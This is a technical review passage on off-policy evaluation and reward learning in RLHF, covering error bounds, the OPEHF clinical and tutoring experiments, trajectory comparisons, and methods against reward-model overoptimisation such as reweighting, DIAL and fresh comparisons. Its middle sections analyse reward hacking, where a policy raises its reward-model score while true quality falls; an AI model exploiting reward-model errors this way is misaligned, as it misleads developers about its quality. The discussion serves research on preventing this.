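With $n_T$ transitions and $n_C$ comparisons per step, the theorem limits the expected absolute error of the estimated value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$H\kappa_T\Big(n_T^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{D}{n_T}}\Big)+H(\kappa_T+\kappa_C)\,n_C^{-\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d}}$$

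The first term comes from learning transitions and the second from learning rewards. The smoothness $\alpha$ is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the functions that the second network has to learn. The dimension $d$ counts the independent ways states and actions vary, which may be far fewer than the $D$ recorded features. The smoothness $\tilde\alpha$ and dimension $\tilde d$ describe the reward function in the same way.

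Suppose $\alpha=2$ and $d=8$. The first exponent is $2/12$, so a million transitions give an error of 0.1. If the reward is simpler, with $\tilde\alpha=4$ and $\tilde d=2$, its exponent is $4/12$ and 1,000 comparisons give the same error. Halving these errors would take 64 times as many transitions but only 8 times as many comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why small sets of human feedback are enough to fine-tune large models. The difference follows from assuming that rewards are simpler than transitions, which the paper does not test experimentally.

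These figures describe how quickly the error falls, not its size in practice. The omitted logarithmic factor alone is about 51 at a million transitions. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues object that existing bounds on reward learning cannot be computed, partly because they depend on the complexity of the reward function class or on optimal parameters that nobody can obtain.

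The paper prints the reward exponent inconsistently. The theorem has $d$ where the discussion below it has $\tilde d$, and the last line of the proof has $\tilde d/(2\tilde\alpha+\tilde d)$. The version above follows from the paper's separate result on reward learning, which bounds the mean squared error by roughly

$$\epsilon^2+\frac{\epsilon^{-2\tilde d/\tilde\alpha}}{n_C}$$

where a smaller $\epsilon$ means a larger network. Setting the two terms equal gives $\epsilon=n_C^{-\tilde\alpha/(2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d)}$. The difference matters, because with $d=8$ in place of $\tilde d=2$, an error of 0.1 would take a million comparisons instead of 1,000. The form in the last line of the proof can't be right, since it would make the error fall faster as rewards became more complicated.

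### Why the two shift factors add

The factors $\kappa_T$ and $\kappa_C$ measure distribution shift. The first compares the states and actions that the target policy visits with those in the transition data, and the second compares them with those that people judged. Each is a sum over steps:

$$\kappa_T=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{1+\chi^2_h(\text{target},\text{transitions})},\qquad \kappa_C=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{1+\chi^2_h(\text{target},\text{comparisons})}$$

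In its unrestricted form, $1+\chi^2_h$ is the average squared ratio of the two visiting frequencies at step $h$. Its reciprocal is the effective sample size as a share of the actual sample size. Li and colleagues use a restricted version that ignores differences between the distributions that cannot be detected with any of the functions in the analysis. This version is never larger than the unrestricted one and can be much smaller.

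In the tutoring example, the unrestricted factor is 1.41 for problem 1 and 1.48 for problem 2. If it stayed at 1.48 for later problems, the factors would sum to about 18 for 12 problems and 35 for 24. By comparison, the square root of the average squared weight for whole trajectories is 64 for 12 problems and 4,096 for 24. The bound also multiplies the sum by $H$, but it still grows far more slowly than an exponential.

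The proof bounds the error by working backwards through the steps. The error at step $h$ is at most the error at step $h+1$, plus the regression error and the reward error at step $h$, all averaged over what the target policy visits. The regression is accurate on the logged pairs, so bounding its error on the target's pairs introduces the factor for transitions. The reward model is accurate on the pairs people compared, so bounding its error on the target's pairs introduces the factor for comparisons. The two factors appear in separate terms of a sum, and Li and colleagues conclude that poor coverage in one data set doesn't amplify the effect of poor coverage in the other.

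That conclusion also requires the compared pairs to resemble the logged pairs. The reward error is also multiplied by $\kappa_T$, because the second network fits labels that contain the fitted reward. At this step, the proof applies the reward model's accuracy on the compared pairs to the logged pairs. If the two sets of pairs differ, the step needs another shift factor, which would multiply $\kappa_T$. An analyst could avoid the problem by using the second network only to estimate the expected value of the next state and adding the fitted reward afterwards. This requires no extra data, because the reward model can score any pair.

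### How realistic the assumptions are

People may find it hard to judge single steps. *RoDiF* (2026), which fine-tunes control policies from human feedback, describes labeling each action as laborious and uses comparisons of whole trajectories instead. It assumes that each step of the preferred trajectory is probably better than the matching step of the other, which is wrong when a trajectory succeeds despite a mistake. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues instead that comparing single states can be easy, since someone rating video game play might look at one frame rather than a full video, and that it gives a richer training signal.

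A more serious difficulty is that raters may judge an action by its later consequences, while the method needs only its immediate reward. In the example, the immediate reward for a first hint is 0.3. If raters instead judged the hint by its full expected benefit of 1.15, which already includes the expected reward of 0.85 from problem 2, the algorithm would add the 0.85 again and return 2.0. Clear instructions might help, but researchers could not detect the double counting from the raters' choices alone.

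Errors in the anchor also build up over a trajectory. If raters treat the anchor as worth 0.1 instead of zero, every fitted reward is 0.1 too low, and the value of a 12-step policy is 1.2 too low. This doesn't change the ranking of policies that run for the same number of steps, but it favors policies that finish early.

Smoothness is least plausible where a small change reverses the judgement, as when one wrong digit spoils a calculation. With $\tilde\alpha=0.5$ and $\tilde d=2$, the reward exponent is only 0.1, so reducing the error to 0.1 would take ten billion comparisons. Li and colleagues also assume that if any function the second network can represent is averaged over the next step, the result is smooth. They cite a result that, without such an assumption, the data needed for evaluation can grow exponentially with the horizon. Fitted Q-evaluation therefore avoids the exponential data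 requirement of importance weights only when this assumption holds.

### When people give one score at the end

In medicine and education, people often can't compare alternatives. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* points out that patients may be unable to have the same surgery several times and rank the experiences. Its framework, OPEHF, instead uses a single score, called the human return, for each trajectory.

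The simplest approach is to treat the score as the last step's reward and set all earlier rewards to zero. Standard estimators can then run, but importance sampling needs the full product of weights, and fitted Q-evaluation has to carry all reward information back from the last step. The researchers prove that knowing the reward at each step would lower the variance of per-decision importance sampling if expected rewards aren't negative and larger weights tend to accompany larger weighted rewards.

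OPEHF therefore tries to reconstruct these immediate human rewards. A recurrent neural network reads the whole trajectory and its score and produces a reward for each step. The training objective has two parts. The first pushes the discounted sum of the rewards towards the recorded score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t = G$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $G$ is the score, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Many sets of rewards satisfy this equation, so the second part asks for similar rewards in similar situations. Another network, a variational autoencoder, compresses the history up to each step into a short list of numbers. It learns to do this by reproducing the states, the program's own rewards and the human score. For each step, the method finds the nearest neighbours in this compressed space and pulls the reward towards $(1-\gamma)G'$, where $G'$ is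 the score of a neighbour's trajectory. Steps that resemble those in highly rated trajectories thus get high rewards.

The target $(1-\gamma)G'$ is the constant reward whose discounted sum over an infinite trajectory is $G'$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the sum reaches 95 per cent of $G'$ over 300 steps but only 11 per cent over 12, so the two parts of the objective conflict in short trajectories.

Reconstruction can also introduce bias. Suppose a student scores 1 after two hints and 0 otherwise. The target policy always gives hints, so its true value is 1, while the logging policy gives a hint with probability 0.5 at each of the two steps. Assigning the whole score to the last step yields the right average, since a quarter of trajectories score 1 and each has weight 4. If the network instead splits each score equally between the steps, per-decision importance sampling gives $0.25+0.5=0.75$. This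 estimate is too low because the first step's reward now depends on the logging policy's second action, and the first step's weight doesn't correct for that. Experiments are needed to determine whether the lower variance is worth the bias.

### The OPEHF experiments

Four people with Parkinson's disease had implanted brain stimulators, and a policy adjusted the strength of stimulation every two seconds for at least 300 steps per session. The policy's own reward penalised strong stimulation and a brain signal associated with the disease. The human return combined the patient's rating from 1 to 10 (50 per cent), hand-grasp speed (25 per cent) and tremor (25 per cent). For each patient, the researchers evaluated six policies and established each policy's true value in more than 100 minutes of clinical testing. The policies' own rewards predicted the human returns poorly, with rank correlations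 between −0.6 and 0.09.

The tutoring data came from 1,288 students who took a university course on probability and statistics over five years. For each of 12 problems, the program told students to work alone, offered hints or showed the solution. The human return was the normalised gain in exam scores from before to after the session, so it measured learning rather than opinion. The researchers used data from the 1,148 students in the first four years to evaluate four policies, which 140 students used in the fifth year.

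In a simulation without human participants, language models generated questions to identify the contents of an image from its caption. A referee model scored how much the dialogue helped. The experiment used data from five mediocre policies to evaluate eight others.

The table compares reconstructing rewards with giving the whole score to the last step. The brain stimulation figures are averages over the four patients. Regret is the share of the best policy's value that a developer would lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimated value.

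| Experiment and estimator | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation, importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Brain stimulation, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 0.04 |
| Tutoring, importance sampling | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| Tutoring, fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
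| Image questions, importance sampling | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.64 | 0.08 → 0.00 |
| Image questions, fitted Q-evaluation | 1.13 → 0.89 | 0.12 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.01 |

Reconstruction improved the ranking in every row and reduced the error in all but one. The doubly robust estimator also had smaller errors with reconstruction in all three experiments. Predicting the score directly from the variational autoencoder worked much worse, with errors between 0.94 and 0.98 for the four patients.

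The benefit for choosing a policy is less clear. Regret was already low for brain stimulation because clinicians had screened out poor policies. For one patient, five of the six true values lay within 5 per cent of one another. In the tutoring test, importance sampling with reconstruction reached a rank correlation of 0.80 but still picked a policy worth 41 per cent less than the best. With four policies, swapping the top two gives that correlation. The true values are also uncertain, since each policy had about 35 students on average. Only the simulation shows a consistent improvement in the choice of policy.

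Importance sampling did no worse than fitted Q-evaluation on brain stimulation, even over 300 steps. In the worst case, though, its error grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is still a reason for caution with policies that differ more from the logged ones than these did.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Recent theory on trajectory comparisons mostly concerns finding a good policy rather than estimating the value of a given one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) bounds the chance of picking the wrong policy using a fixed set of such comparisons. PARL, a framework that joins reward learning and policy learning, also uses trajectories. These results are still relevant to evaluation, because accurately evaluating every candidate policy would also identify the best one.

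Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many more trajectories are needed when one noisy score per trajectory replaces a reward at every step. If the score is on average the sum of the step rewards, the number of trajectories needed grows as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With a reward at every step, the known lower bound grows as $H^3$. For 12 steps, ignoring constants, that is 12 times as many trajectories. The increase appears even with only one state per step and two actions, so it comes from compressing the rewards into one number, not from poor coverage.

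Replacing scores with Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories does not change the leading dependence on the horizon, but it adds constants that describe the comparison model, and these can be important. When the total rewards of two trajectories differ by 12, the worse one wins about 6 times in a million under the standard logistic curve, so comparisons give almost no information about the exact size of the gap.

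Evaluation is much harder if a trajectory succeeds only when every step does. An example is a combination lock with two options at each of 30 steps. A logging policy that chooses at random tries both options at every step about equally often, so it covers single steps very well. But only about one trajectory in a billion opens the lock, and the failures give almost no information about which steps were right. Ren and Xie prove that in such problems with $H$ steps, any method may need a number of trajectories proportional to $2^H$. Fitted Q-evaluation can't avoid this requirement, because the labels lack the necessary information.

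Recording partial progress can help evaluators tell AI agents apart. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, compares agents by how early their runs earn reward, rather than only by whether they succeed. Across several benchmarks, comparing final success left about 75 per cent of comparisons tied, while comparing trajectories left about 35 per cent tied. The preferences come from a rule about timing, not from people, so they are useful only if earlier progress is better. The measure compares existing runs, so a new agent still needs runs of its own.

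## Why do reward models fail as the policy changes, and does reweighting help?

The estimators described so far judge a target policy that stays fixed. In RLHF, the policy keeps changing while the reward model usually stays the same, so the average score becomes a direct-method estimate for a different policy at every step. Its expected error is the reward model's average error on that policy's answers:

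$$\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted reward and $r$ is the true one, measured from the same zero point. Training can raise the estimate by finding answers that people like better or answers that the reward model overrates.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality people see stalls or falls. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower a policy's performance as measured by a stronger reward model. The textbook therefore advises developers to test the finished policy with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

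A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose one prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The logging policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The reward model can only multiply an answer's length (1, 2 or 3) by a number $\theta$, so it cannot fit these rewards. With unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of the logging policy's answers, the best-fitting $\theta$ is 0.35. It is positive because most comparisons between different answers are between short and medium, and people usually prefer the medium one.

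The table gives the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem for this reward model, with the logging policy as the reference:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of long answers | Average score | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.12 |

A little training mostly replaces short answers with medium ones, which is an improvement. More training replaces medium answers with long ones, and the true reward drops below its starting point even though the score keeps rising.

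### Why more data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that this failure can persist even with unlimited data. The paper assumes a misspecified reward model, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches people's true preferences. The best parameters are then a compromise that depends on the answers in the data.

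Let $\mu$ be the logging policy and $\pi_i$ the policy at a later stage of training. Write $\ell_\pi(\phi)$ for the expected Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. As comparisons of the logging policy's answers accumulate, the fitted parameters approach $\phi^\circ$, which minimises $\ell_\mu$. Training at stage $i$ needs $\phi^*$, which minimises $\ell_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

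$$\ell_{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ)\;\ge\;\ell_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

With a misspecified model, the two sides are usually equal only at the start, when $\pi_i=\mu$. In the example, the policy trained with $\beta=0.2$ gives short, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.07, 0.41 and 0.52. The best $\theta$ for pairs from that policy is −0.45, so the original model's estimate of 0.35 has the wrong sign. Another million comparisons from the logging policy would only make that estimate more precise.

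A correctly specified model does not have this problem. The expected loss on any pair of answers is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. If one set of parameters gives the true probability for every pair, it minimises the loss whichever policy supplies the pairs. In the example, a model with a separate score for each length would learn the rewards 0, 1 and 0, up to a constant, from the logging policy's data and would need no adjustment as the policy changed.

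Even a flexible reward model needs data that cover the answers it scores. If the logging policy gave the long answer once in 10,000 times, a data set of ordinary size would contain almost no evidence about it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes overoptimisation to uncertainty about such poorly covered answers. Reweighting can help when a model fits some well-covered answers at the expense of others, but when evidence is scarce it only gives a few noisy comparisons more influence.

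It is hard to say which explanation applies to a real reward model. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a single number multiplied by length. But averaged preferences can form a cycle, as in the example of three raters, and no reward function fits a cycle exactly.

### Weighting both answers

The obvious way to estimate $\ell_{\pi_i}$ is to have people compare the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the comparisons already collected, in a method they call Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. If $\pi_i$ had written the pairs, the probability of a record with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ would be proportional to

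$$P(x)\;\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_i(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

For the logging policy, the expression is the same with $\mu$ in place of $\pi_i$. Dividing one by the other cancels the probability of the prompt and the unknown probability of the preference, which leaves

$$\ell_{\pi_i}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w;\phi)-r(x,y_l;\phi)\big)\right]$$

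This loss needs a weight for both answers, whereas the win rate against the logging policy needs a weight for only one. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the current policy's average reward, so the reward model must be accurate on pairs where both answers come from that policy.

In the example, comparisons of short with medium answers get a weight of 0.15, short with long 0.83, and medium with long 4.7. Fitting the length-only model to the reweighted comparisons gives −0.45, the best value for the current policy, without any new labels.

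That value is still a compromise. If training continues from the current policy with $\beta=0.2$, the policy overshoots towards short answers and the true reward falls from 0.41 to 0.36. A stronger penalty, $\beta=0.5$, would instead raise it to 0.51. Always giving the medium answer would earn 1, but a score based only on length can never rank that answer above both of the others, so no sequence of such rounds can take the true reward above 0.515. Ackermann and colleagues also caution that correcting the reward model does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

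Their theorem limits the excess loss from fitting the weighted model to $N$ comparisons. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\ell_{\pi_i}(\tilde\phi)-\ell_{\pi_i}(\phi^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak R_N+WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\tilde\phi$ are the fitted parameters and $\mathfrak R_N$ measures the flexibility of the reward model, which shrinks as $N$ grows. With their 278,496 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.005. But if the policy makes every token of two 106-token answers 5 per cent more probable, the pair's weight is $1.05^{212}$, or about 31,000. The last term is then at least 160 times the largest possible loss. Weights that vary this much would also leave a tiny effective sample size.

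### The training loop

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be too expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues work in rounds. The logging policy, a model after supervised fine-tuning, writes all the pairs once. Each round then has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the stored comparisons, weighted for the current policy. In the opening round every weight is 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 generated answers, using the new reward model and a KL penalty for leaving the policy that began the round.
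3. Reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the average reward for a prompt and is out of date once the reward model changes.

Ackermann and colleagues move the KL reference each round because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. The move also weakens the penalty. If the reward model stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, the formula for the best penalised policy would give, after $i$ rounds,

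$$\pi_{i+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(i\,\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

After $i$ rounds, moving the reference each round gives the same policy that a single round would reach with the penalty divided by $i$. Moving the reference also removes the restraint on the importance weights, which compare the current policy with the logging policy. After the first round, nothing directly penalises the distance between those two policies.

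The researchers control the weights by flattening them. They limit the ratio for each pair and then raise it to a small power:

$$w=\left(\frac{\rho}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\rho}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the main language-model experiments, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\eta=0.001$. The power alone would turn a ratio of $e^{100}$ into $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. The limit keeps the ratio below 10 before the power applies, so no weight exceeds about 1.002. A pair that the current policy makes $e^{100}$ times less probable still has a weight of 0.90. If all weights fall between 0.90 and 1.002, the effective sample size is over 99 per cent of the data, but reweighting hardly changes the fit. In the example with three lengths, these settings would move $\theta$ by less than 0.001, whereas the full correction moves it from 0.35 to −0.45.

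The appendix suggests that for answers of 106 tokens, this power roughly equals taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a pair with 212 tokens in total, that mean would require a power of about 0.005, so the actual weights are even flatter.

### Results with a reward model standing in for people

Ackermann and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, instead of human raters to label the training pairs and later to evaluate the finished policies. This setup makes overoptimisation easy to measure because researchers can query the source of the preferences at any time. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled the winner, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human choices.

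The main task was summarising Reddit posts. A policy's win rate is the share of its summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries in the data set. For Pythia 1B, a small open language model, standard PPO reached 62.9 per cent and three rounds of the new method reached 73.6 per cent, averaged over three runs. The standard deviations were 2.7 and 1.7 points. The other rows in the table come from single runs:

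| Model and task | DPO | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

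The 6.9B runs replaced PPO with GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value network. Three rounds beat the standard algorithm in every comparison, though by only about 3 points on the chatbot task. The result for summaries held when a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, both provided the labels and judged the outputs, with win rates of 57.0 per cent for PPO and 70.4 per cent for three rounds.

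Training on more answers doesn't explain the gain on summaries, because PPO and the three-round method both trained on 300,000 generated answers, and the two-round method on only 200,000. Three rounds took about 19 per cent longer than PPO on eight A100 processors (653 minutes against 549). In a single run, two further rounds raised the win rate from 71.7 to 74.9 per cent.

### What caused the gain?

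The full method differs from PPO in its refitted reward model, its moved KL reference and its resets. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately in one run each with Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Two rounds of the full method | 68.6% |
| Three rounds of the full method | 71.7% |

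Moving the reference, without any reweighting, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and three rounds. How much the reweighted reward model contributes depends on how long the run with the moved reference lasted, which the paper doesn't state. If it lasted two rounds, its 67.5 per cent should be compared with the 68.6 per cent reached after two rounds with the reweighted model, and the gap of 1.1 points is smaller than the usual variation between runs. If it lasted three, the gap is 4.2 points.

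Even a gap of 4.2 points might not come from the weights. Each round fits a new reward model, which can make different random errors from the last one. A policy that had learned to exploit the old model's errors might then lose that advantage, even if every comparison had a weight of 1. Refitting the model each round with equal weights would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control.

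Varying the strength of the weights gives indirect evidence about whether reweighting caused most of the gain. In another series of two-round runs, on a slightly different version of Pythia 1B, PPO won 64.4 per cent of comparisons. With no limit on the ratios, raising them to powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent. A ratio of $e^{100}$ becomes a weight of about 1.1 at a power of 0.001 and about 20 at a power of 0.03. If reweighting had caused most of the gain, using weights so much closer to the correct ones would probably have made a visible difference, although greater noise could have cancelled the benefit.

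The theory also predicts that refitting the reward model more often should help, since each fit is accurate only near the policy it was made for. But in the experiments, refitting after 25,000 or 50,000 answers worked worse than refitting after 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the reset value network needs time to become accurate again, which may hide the benefit of more frequent refitting.

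*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of moving the KL reference, by repeatedly resetting it to the current policy while leaving the reward model unchanged. This raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Three rounds of reweighting reached 73.6 per cent on the same summarisation task with the same gold model, but the runs aren't directly comparable because the 2026 experiment used GRPO, tuned the penalty weight, and trained for more steps.

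A weaker penalty doesn't explain this gain either. The researchers tried many fixed values of $\beta$ and a schedule that divided $\beta$ by the round number, but none did as well as moving the reference. They propose that long training within each round leads the policy to flatter regions of the reward model, where small changes to the policy barely change the score. If true quality varies smoothly, a sharp peak in the score is more likely to be an error. In a run with Pythia 1B, the policy moved towards answers that the fixed reward model scored more accurately. The reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell towards the end of each round, as did the size of the gradient.

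The mathematical argument for this account assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't strictly cover text. The benefit of moving the reference policy also varies by task. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B on summaries, it changed the win rate from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent. On a set of general instructions, the largest model tested had a win rate of 49.2 per cent with a moving reference and 52.8 per cent with an ordinary KL penalty. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, reached 59.2 per cent in the same test.

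The experiments support the training loop much more than importance weighting. The clearest test of the weights is a toy problem in the 2025 paper, with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of only four hidden units. With the full weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard PPO stalled. As in the three-length example, the reward model is too simple and the logging policy covers the good actions well.

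### Adapting the reward model to unlabelled answers

A developer can generate any number of answers from the current policy, even if nobody has compared them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such answers to adapt the reward model. Its method, DIAL, trains a language model with two outputs. The first is an ordinary reward, fitted to the labelled comparisons. The second is a critic, which is trained to distinguish the labelled data from the new answers using the model's internal representation of each answer. The language model is trained to make the two sets of representations indistinguishable, so that what the reward output learned from the labelled answers may carry over to the new ones.

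The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the least average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance is useful even when the two distributions don't overlap, and estimating it requires no logging probabilities. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

$$\text{error on new answers}\;\le\;\text{error on labelled answers}+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

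where $K$ limits how fast the reward can change as an answer changes. The proof overlooks a necessary condition, which is that answers close together must also be similar in quality. If the model represents an excellent new answer and a poor labelled one almost identically, the distance between them is tiny but the reward for the new answer is wrong.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a version of this risk. Suppose a model is trained to find the odd one out in lists of fruit that contain one vegetable. It could match its representations of fruit and vegetables and still learn to pick whatever isn't fruit. That rule fails on lists of vegetables that contain one fruit.

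One test of DIAL during RLHF used 227 questions from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing innocent ones such as "How do I kill a Python process". A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO for 20 passes over the questions. After each pass, the model wrote one new answer per question, and DIAL adapted the reward model to those answers. Over three runs, the model's accuracy at complying or refusing correctly rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out questions. The test is small, and judging whether to comply is much simpler than judging which of two essays is better.

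DIAL helped only slightly in a separate test on student essays, which did not use RLHF. The reward models were trained on labelled fragments of student arguments and then scored full essays. Their correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 without adaptation to 0.58 with DIAL. A model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86, so DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap.

Other methods also replace human labels with information from the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model so the scores can adjust during training without a full refit. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model using the policy's own answers and a learned estimate of the average reward for each prompt. An older approach generates several answers per prompt, groups those that agree in meaning, and labels an answer from the largest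 group as the winner. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, it reached 57.1 per cent, below plain PPO, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Agreement may help identify the correct answer to a factual question, but it is of little use in judging which summary is better written.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers directly provides the information that these methods have to infer. This approach needs no importance weights and works whether the original problem was misspecification or poor coverage. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns of a different risk, which is that the policy then determines the data used to train its own reward model. If the policy stops producing varied answers, people never see the ones that would expose the reward model's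 errors.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much fresh comparisons can save. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

- **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the pairs, and the reward model is then fixed.
- **Periodic:** the latest policy writes a new set of 25,600 pairs at a time, and each time the researchers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
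- **Online:** the policy and reward model both change after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with exploration:** the algorithm also asks about the pairs on which 100 variants of the reward model disagree most.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method with 200,000. The periodic and ordinary online methods also did much better than the offline one, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction. The researchers' figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

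Their offline method was a strong baseline. Its KL reference was a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, so it already followed the policy during training. The researchers also kept the checkpoint with the best win rate on test prompts, which guards against overoptimisation late in training. Fresh comparisons therefore provided a benefit that moving the reference and stopping early did not.

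They did not make training stable by themselves. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. The experiment used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than human raters, to make the choices and evaluate the results. The tenfold reduction in comparisons may therefore not carry over to people, who are less consistent and disagree with one another.

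Reweighting might still help the periodic method. By its last full round before 200,000 comparisons, only one seventh of the data came from the latest policy, yet every comparison counted equally. Weights could make the reward model fit the recent answers more closely, and they would be less extreme than if the starting policy had generated all the answers. Neither Asghari and colleagues nor the 2025 paper on reweighting tested this combination.

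## What is gained by treating reward learning and policy learning as one problem?

Fresh comparisons keep a reward model up to date, but each refit still treats the latest data as fixed. The reward model affects the next round of data, because it determines which policy the developer trains, and people then compare that policy's answers. Bilevel optimisation accounts for this loop by choosing a reward based on the policy it is expected to produce.

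### An upper problem and a lower problem

In a bilevel problem, a lower decision responds to an upper one. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a government that sets taxes knowing that households will adjust how much they work. In a simplified version, a worker who faces tax rate $t$ chooses hours $h$ to maximise take-home pay minus a penalty for effort, $(1-t)h-\tfrac12h^2$. The best choice is $h^*=1-t$.

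The government wants to maximise its revenue, $th$. If it took the worker's hours as fixed, it would raise the tax to 100 per cent, and the worker would stop working. If it anticipates that the worker will choose $h = 1-t$, its revenue is $t(1-t)$, which is highest at a tax of 50 per cent.

In PARL, the reward parameters $\phi$ take the place of the tax and the policy parameters $\theta$ take the place of the hours. The lower level finds the policy with the highest expected total reward, $V(\phi,\theta)$. The upper level judges the reward by how well it predicts people's choices between two trajectories from that policy:

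$$\max_\phi\;G(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau,\tau',z)\big],\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta V(\phi,\theta)$$

Here $\ell_\phi$ is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward gives to the person's actual choice $z$.

### What ordinary RLHF leaves out

Iterative RLHF trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons of its trajectories, refits the reward to them, and repeats. Each refit maximises the same log-likelihood but holds the trajectories fixed, as if changing $\phi$ would not change the policy that generates them. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this objective is incorrect and leads to misaligned policies.

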